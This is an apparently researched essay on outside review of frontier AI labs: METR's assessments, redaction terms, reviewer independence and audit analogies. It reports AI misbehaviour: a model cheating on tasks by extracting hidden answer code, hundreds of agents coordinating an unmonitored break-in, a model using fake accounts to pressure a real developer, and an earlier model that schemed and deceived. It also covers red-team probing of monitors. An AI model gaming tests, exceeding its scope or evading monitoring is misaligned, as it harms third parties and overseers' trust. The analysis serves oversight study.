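METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become much more robust within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack without the company's knowledge. OpenAI had started those agents itself as part of a test, so the incident was not quite what METR had described, but it was close enough to make the warning look well judged.

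None of the four companies is known to have changed a release because of the report. The report also discussed findings from a separate exercise, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR staff member probed Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. The staff member found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. For METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to the questionnaire from the four-company assessment.

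For that evaluation, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the raw text of its reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

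| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Because the outside test had not settled the question, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

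METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had caught several incidents and reported them to METR, which took this, along with OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, as a sign that the company would also catch something worse. The Hugging Face break-in began the following month, in tests that OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover. METR was right that the monitoring caught a good deal, but those incidents were weak evidence about unmonitored activity. METR had itself warned that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's systems.

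### Investigating incidents

After the break-in, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor investigated why the agents had behaved as they did. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

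The investigators had 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Three people dividing the transcripts over six days would each have had to read about 70 a day. The investigators used AI agents running on OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and made overconfident claims. MINT Research adds that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. If the investigators had stopped with the first batch, they could have unknowingly published a misleading account.

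Outside reviewers found that about 1,200 separate agents had discovered a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack. Each had its own assignment, but many set theirs aside just to help the others.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, compared this outside report with the technical report OpenAI published the same day. In his view, OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and offered little on the company's decisions or safety culture, while the outside report revealed how the agents had organised themselves. The difference affects what a developer should do next, because a company can patch a security hole, but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that nobody yet has a good way to oversee large groups of cooperating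 agents.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident that occurred while it was testing Claude Mythos 5 for hacking ability. It had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

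Anthropic and the institute published separate studies of the behaviour in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised they were being tested. The clearest change was that the institute stopped giving models internet access as a standard part of its hacking tests.

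### Corrected arguments, corrected facts and changed decisions

The reviews have most often improved a company's written reasoning. Anthropic clarified claims, added evidence and removed weak arguments in several reports. This has some value because clearer arguments are easier for readers to challenge. But the number of issues METR dropped measures how much the text improved, and a report can become more convincing without the model becoming any safer. Some of METR's main objections also remained after the revisions. It doubted Anthropic's tests in both 2025 and March 2026 because models might recognise them as tests, and it criticised the staff survey in two consecutive reviews.

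Factual corrections are rarer and more informative. Anthropic withdrew its statement about training pressure and admitted that it had miscounted a survey answer. It also found the fourth break-in because it had to gather transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search relied on an AI agent, partly for speed. In all three cases, Anthropic already had the information, and its staff checked it more carefully because an outsider was going to read the result.

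The corrections also depended on Anthropic's honesty. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated its first answer about training pressure. METR acknowledged that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into training Opus 4 than earlier models.

None of METR's reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release, and most came too late to do so. Opus 4 and 4.1 were already in use when the pilot review began, and METR finished its reviews of Opus 4.6 weeks or months after that model's public release. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that its April verdict did not apply to that model.

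In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version and wrote in the model's system card that the company had noticed the underlying problem independently and believed it had since reduced it. Apollo's advice may have added urgency, but Anthropic's account does not establish that the advice changed its decision.

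OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 had other causes. The company held back Astra because of its own assessment of the model's hacking ability. On 18 August, it announced that it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). That was eight days before the outside investigation of the break-in was published. The investigators may have told OpenAI something before then, but the attack itself was reason enough to slow down.

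Reviewers have had more effect on smaller decisions. Anthropic fixed weaknesses in its monitoring, and after METR advised it to avoid unnecessary pressure on models' reasoning, it proposed steps to do so in future training. These changes could matter a good deal if later models are better at hiding what they do.

Critics doubt that such reviews could force a larger change. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The reviews so far are consistent with this view but don't prove it, because METR agreed every time that the risk was low and so had no reason to ask Anthropic to withdraw a model. Nobody yet knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

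METR's agreement is also less useful for future decisions than it looks. In both of its reviews of Opus 4.6, METR drew reassurance from the model's wide use without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before a release does not have that evidence. METR wrote in April that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have classed some of its objections as critical if Anthropic could not provide enough. The same report might therefore have failed a review before the model's release.

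### What companies left out

All the companies in these reviews took part voluntarily, so the public record probably makes the industry look better than it is. Suppose 20 companies consider a review and 5 of them would do badly. If those 5 decline or drop out, the public sees 15 favourable reviews. In the four-company exercise, participants could leave without any announcement until they approved the use of their information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

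The companies that stayed may also have received gentler treatment. METR acknowledged that it needed good relations with them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report does not identify which of the four companies had the worst safeguards.

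Companies can also choose what a review covers. METR did not examine the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report, and said that it lacked expertise in that field. Anthropic later disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. METR was reviewing another section of the same report during the last weeks of that period. A biosecurity reviewer with access to the company's records might have found the gap, but only by checking where the classifiers ran in addition to how well they worked.

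Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request its own review of the August report but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

Still, Anthropic agreed to reviews that could embarrass it. It could have vetoed METR's April review, which found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, but it let METR publish. That is good evidence that Anthropic will accept criticism when the reviewer agrees that the risk is low. It is much weaker evidence of how the company would treat a finding of high risk, and it is no evidence of how developers that have never invited an outside reviewer would act.

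## What reviewers may publish

METR's critical April review of Anthropic became public only because Anthropic chose not to veto it. Agreements between developers and reviewers determine how much of the reviewers' work outsiders can read, and these agreements changed considerably during 2026.

### From draft to publication

The reviewer usually sends the company a draft. Company staff check it for factual errors, trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, then ask for changes. Some agreements let the company insist on those changes. A redaction right lets the company remove information from the report, and a veto lets it stop publication. After any redactions, the reviewer checks whether the remaining text still supports the conclusions and, if the agreement allows it, states what is missing.

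Suppose a company claims its filter stops 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. A reviewer tries 500 such requests, and 40 get through, all worded in the same unusual way. The reviewer's draft report includes the wording, the count and the conclusion that the filter falls short of the claim. If the company removes only the wording, readers still learn that the filter stopped 92% of the test requests, and attackers don't learn how to beat it. If the company also removes the count, readers know the claim was wrong but can't tell whether the filter missed 2% or 20%. If the company blocks the report, readers continue to believe that the filter stops 99% of requests.

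A note that the company removed "some details of the test" would not help readers much, because it would be true in both of the first two cases. Under the approach to transparency that METR set out in October 2026, it has the right to disclose whether a company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

Readers cannot get the missing information by asking METR's staff. METR tells employees not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. It also warns them that even confirming they have no access to something can reveal information.

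### How the terms have changed

METR left some material out of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, later said the omissions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions.

METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

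Anthropic had even broader powers over the October review of its August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though they expected different terms in future. On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that let it require narrow redactions to METR's reports but not veto them. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish than METR.

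| METR publication | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval, and block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR kept its conclusions and tone |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
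| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review on misalignment, when it could veto the text, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, after it had lost that power. The main reason is probably that METR had seen much more by November. The October review drew only on the internal version of one risk report, while the November assessment drew on data about how Anthropic trains its models. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a company interferes. A veto can also affect a report without being used, if the reviewer softens a draft to avoid a dispute.

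A report without redactions can still depend on unpublished evidence. Anthropic's February section on automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public saw only in summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the full evidence. A statement on redactions would be more useful if it also covered evidence that a company left out of its report.

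### METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the most important test so far of what a reviewer with deep access can publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied test scores for released and unreleased models, staffing data, employee surveys and figures on the computing power used to train models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

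For its main public measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. To place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, it could use the date when most employees gained access to them. The scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

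That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

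Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

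METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before, that means AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and other causes add 0.2 times the old rate. The interviews did not rule out other explanations. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

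Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed much of the support for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

The public version of METR's assessment omits its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration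 over the next year, but readers cannot check which obstacles it considered or how thoroughly it looked.

The published evidence is still useful. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its usual pace. The scores of later unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. But from the public figures alone, a reader could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. A reader who settles on a factor of about two is trusting METR's interpretation of the unpublished evidence. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

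### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private writing. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors on 14 August.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR worked through the private figures and found that one leading indicator was 1.97 times the old pace. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

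The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's framework has a threshold at 2, even though the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. Readers of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was below the threshold, but the private version showed that it might already be above it.

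METR's other publication of 5 November reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. That week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's figures that Anthropic had already met it.

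Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the most important uncertainty, and the need to protect trade secrets does not explain that omission. Anthropic could have said that the factor might exceed two without showing a rival how to go faster. Outsiders learned about the private wording nearly twelve weeks after the Benzinga article, when Anthropic had already released another pair of models.

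### Cotra's case for evidence first

After the summer's break-ins, many people proposed having outside evaluators verify developers' promises to slow down, check their arguments for safety or audit their compliance. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this was premature. She was writing about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, and thinks the science of that risk is at an early stage.

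A reviewer can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be shown false. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for that, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. For example, companies report their models' results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. The industry will probably need shared standards, and writing good ones requires knowing what companies do now and how well it works.

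Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence. Investigators would work like scientists, proposing hypotheses about a risk, looking for creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the data behind their conclusions as they could. She sees three main benefits.

First, companies could learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so their staff read one another's system cards and risk reports. Cotra often talks to researchers who do this to solve practical problems such as monitoring, but the documents rarely contain enough detail to copy a method and test it.

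Publication would also bring in scientists who do not work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from moving quickly, so Cotra expects them to favour different trade-offs between safety and speed. Finally, publication would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders struggle to tell whether the investigation was demanding or lenient, and a company can more easily get away with hiring a lenient reviewer.

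Cotra's essay on the November assessment shows how an outsider can reason from partial evidence. Suppose that larger training runs and better methods had each contributed one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four units while training runs still contribute one, better methods must contribute three, triple their earlier contribution. Under other reasonable assumptions the factor is smaller, and Cotra uses a range of about two to three.

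She then assumes that researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times as much because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

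Readers can dispute the details of this calculation. For instance, if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling discoveries would take only about five times the labour. But readers cannot examine the assumption that AI caused most of the acceleration, because the reasons for it are missing. If hiring caused most of it instead, Cotra's estimate would be much too high.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as she could, but nobody can say that about the November assessment.

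### The case for publishing only a verdict

In other industries, people rely on reviews whose evidence they never see. A financial auditor examines a company's private records and publishes an opinion on its accounts, but keeps the working papers confidential. American bank examiners also keep their ratings of individual banks secret, partly because a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money. The public sees formal enforcement orders and, for the largest banks, the results of stress tests, which estimate how they would cope with a severe recession.

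Confidentiality encourages companies to show reviewers more. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, and that it gives evaluators deep access instead. METR also sees value in letting developers share technical details confidentially. If Anthropic had been required to publish everything METR saw, it would probably have shown METR much less, and the public might not have learned that progress had roughly doubled.

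Published details can also help attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Publishing exact instructions for exploiting these before OpenAI had fixed them would have been reckless. This risk justifies delay more than permanent secrecy, since software researchers routinely give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public.

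The risk that published details will help rivals is harder to deal with. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other labs could learn from the details how to speed up. If faster AI development is dangerous, this reason concerns safety as well as profit. But a company could also give it as an excuse for removing anything that might embarrass it, and readers cannot tell which motive is behind a redaction. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

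Anthropic's reason only partly conflicts with Cotra's first benefit. She wants companies to learn how others monitor and align their models, whereas Anthropic says it wants to hide what makes its research faster. A reviewer could publish the first kind of detail and withhold the second. But some evidence would be of both kinds, such as a change in training that makes a model more capable and better behaved.

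The comparison with auditing is also weak in a way that supports Cotra's view. An auditor's opinion is useful without the working papers because it refers to published accounting rules, and regulators can inspect the papers to check the auditor's work. Developers and evaluators have no such rules for assessing the risk of loss of control. When METR and Anthropic agree that a risk is "low", readers do not know what probability either has in mind, and no regulator routinely checks METR's confidential evidence.

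Someone other than the public could check whether redactions are justified. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same access could also review the redactions and report whether they were justified. Both arrangements would make it riskier for a company to hide a bad result by claiming it must stay secret, though outside scientists still couldn't study the evidence.

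### What each kind of report tells an outsider

How much a reviewer has to publish depends on whether an outsider wants to check a developer's compliance, how well its measures work, or its choice of standard.

| What the reviewer publishes | Did the developer do what it said? | Do its measures work? | Is the standard right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | Usually enough, if the commitment is precise and the reviewer is trustworthy | Only the reviewer's opinion | No help |
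| A verdict, some evidence and a statement of what is missing | Enough, and readers can spot commitments that nobody checked | Experts can test part of the argument and see where they have to trust the reviewer | Some of the facts needed for a debate |
| Nearly all the evidence and methods | Enough, but often more than readers need | Experts can form their own view, though attackers may benefit too | Most of the facts, but people still have to choose |

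When a company has promised to test every model before its staff use it, reviewers can report that it did so in all 12 cases, and readers learn most of what they want to know without seeing the records. A verdict that a safeguard "works" is much less informative, because two competent reviewers could try different attacks and disagree about how many failures matter.

People need less technical detail to judge a standard, but they do need the company to say honestly where it stands. They can discuss whether Anthropic should slow down when AI doubles its pace of research without knowing how it trains its models. Some may think the threshold should be lower, and others that a doubling is no reason to stop. They could not discuss this properly in August, because Anthropic had told them the threshold was still ahead and withheld the fact that it might already have passed it.

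## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Readers who can't see a reviewer's evidence have to rely on the reviewer's judgment, so they need to know what might have influenced it. A frontier developer usually chooses its own reviewers and decides how long they stay, and it sometimes pays them.

### How an honest reviewer can be lenient

Much of a reviewer's work consists of close calls. METR has to decide whether an objection to a risk report is minor, significant or critical. Someone testing a safeguard has to decide when to stop looking for a way around it. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with the company can decide each one in the company's favour without writing anything false, and may not notice. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial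 once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

Paid reviewers have a reason to want the company's goodwill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has a $2 million annual contract and that a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Writing that report costs the firm $600,000 in expected revenue next year. An unpaid reviewer can still lose access, which may hurt more than losing a fee, because no other company can supply the same models and records. Reviewers who own shares in the developer lose money if their findings delay a release. Those who hope to work there have a reason not to make enemies, and those with friends on the staff may find the company's explanations easier to believe.

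A company can also get a lenient review when none of this influences anyone. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, and five honest reviewers would each estimate it with a typical error of a factor of three in either direction. If the company can tell from their past work who will give the lowest estimate, and hires that reviewer, the published estimate will typically be about 1 in 3,500. A reviewer chosen at random would be as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it.

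Who pays seems to matter in credit ratings, which are also expert judgments about risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions in three seasons and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors already had to recertify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants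 paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random, in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
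- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work with a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

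The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent measurements. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
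|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles: audit readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: extra share of readings within the limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

At the plants that chose their own auditors, 7% of audit readings for particles were over the limit, compared with 59% of back-checks. Across all pollutants, the new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned to, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

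Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

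The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. With a central pool but no assignment, for example, plants would still have had a reason to shop for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped on its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

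Reviewing AI differs from auditing Gujarat's plants in several ways. Many of Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers, whereas the worry about AI evaluators is mostly that they will be too generous in close calls. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way. A second AI evaluator could repeat some tests and reread the evidence behind a sample of claims, which would catch careless or slanted work, though the two might disagree for honest reasons. The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

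Back-checks would also have to be more frequent for AI, because each evaluator does fewer reviews. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a one in five chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants had a 96% chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that completed three reviews a year would have only a 49% chance. To reach 96%, someone would have to recheck about two of every three reviews.

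### Accountants, aircraft makers and bank examiners

The auditor Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off Enron work.

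Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although independent directors now make the choice. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had testified that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The board has had trouble with conflicts of interest too. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from people who had left the board to work at KPMG or were hoping to work there.

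Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation and would follow government-approved standards. Its inspectors could read the confidential evidence behind a review and tell the public whether the conclusion was reasonable. But until there are published rules for AI like those for company accounts, the inspectors would only add a second opinion.

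The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees carry out part of the certification on its behalf, and Boeing selected and paid those who did this for the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down, and made it more powerful during development without telling the FAA staff responsible for pilot training. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure while doing the FAA's work. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people chosen for these roles and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

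An outside evaluator working inside an AI company is more independent than those Boeing employees were, since the company's managers don't decide the evaluator's salary or promotion. But the FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX and used it. Crash investigators could also establish from the wreckage what had gone wrong, whereas a misjudged AI risk may leave no trace until much later.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot send away. Federal law also makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have overseen. Even so, examiners can become too close to the people they supervise. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision, and people interviewed for it described examiners who deferred to the banks.

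American banks have also had some choice of regulator. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The agency's examiners recorded serious problems at the bank for years without forcing it to fix them, and Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010. So public employment alone does not make a reviewer tough. The comparison with AI fails mainly because METR's evaluators have no legal powers and no equivalent of the rules on how much capital a bank must hold. Even a deferential bank examiner has powers to use if something changes, but METR would have only what Anthropic had agreed to.

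### The dispute over METR

METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts free use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment at Anthropic and used free tokens from the company, the units in which developers sell access to a model, mostly to analyse data. In a "note on independence" attached to its test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but Anthropic still controlled most of the evidence.

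METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In September, Gyges quoted this disclosure and argued that it understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and so might an accountant whose manager had done so. By that standard, Gyges thinks, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

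Gyges also objects to METR's finances. Free tokens are worth money, possibly millions of dollars, even if METR would never sell them. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the charity now called Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, that charity's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR appears to have mostly cut this tie, but its recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would go to METR but concedes that this cannot be proved. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

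These ties are a good reason to doubt METR's independence, but they do not show that METR changed a conclusion. Some of its conduct suggests independence, including its criticism of Anthropic's February report and the doubts it raised in November about the early-warning threshold. But its need for good relations with the companies affected what it left out of its four-company report, and it has always agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An independent reviewer would also have agreed if the risk really was low, so the agreement alone does not show that METR was captured. Giving the same evidence to a second reviewer without these ties would test METR's independence better than reading its reports more closely.

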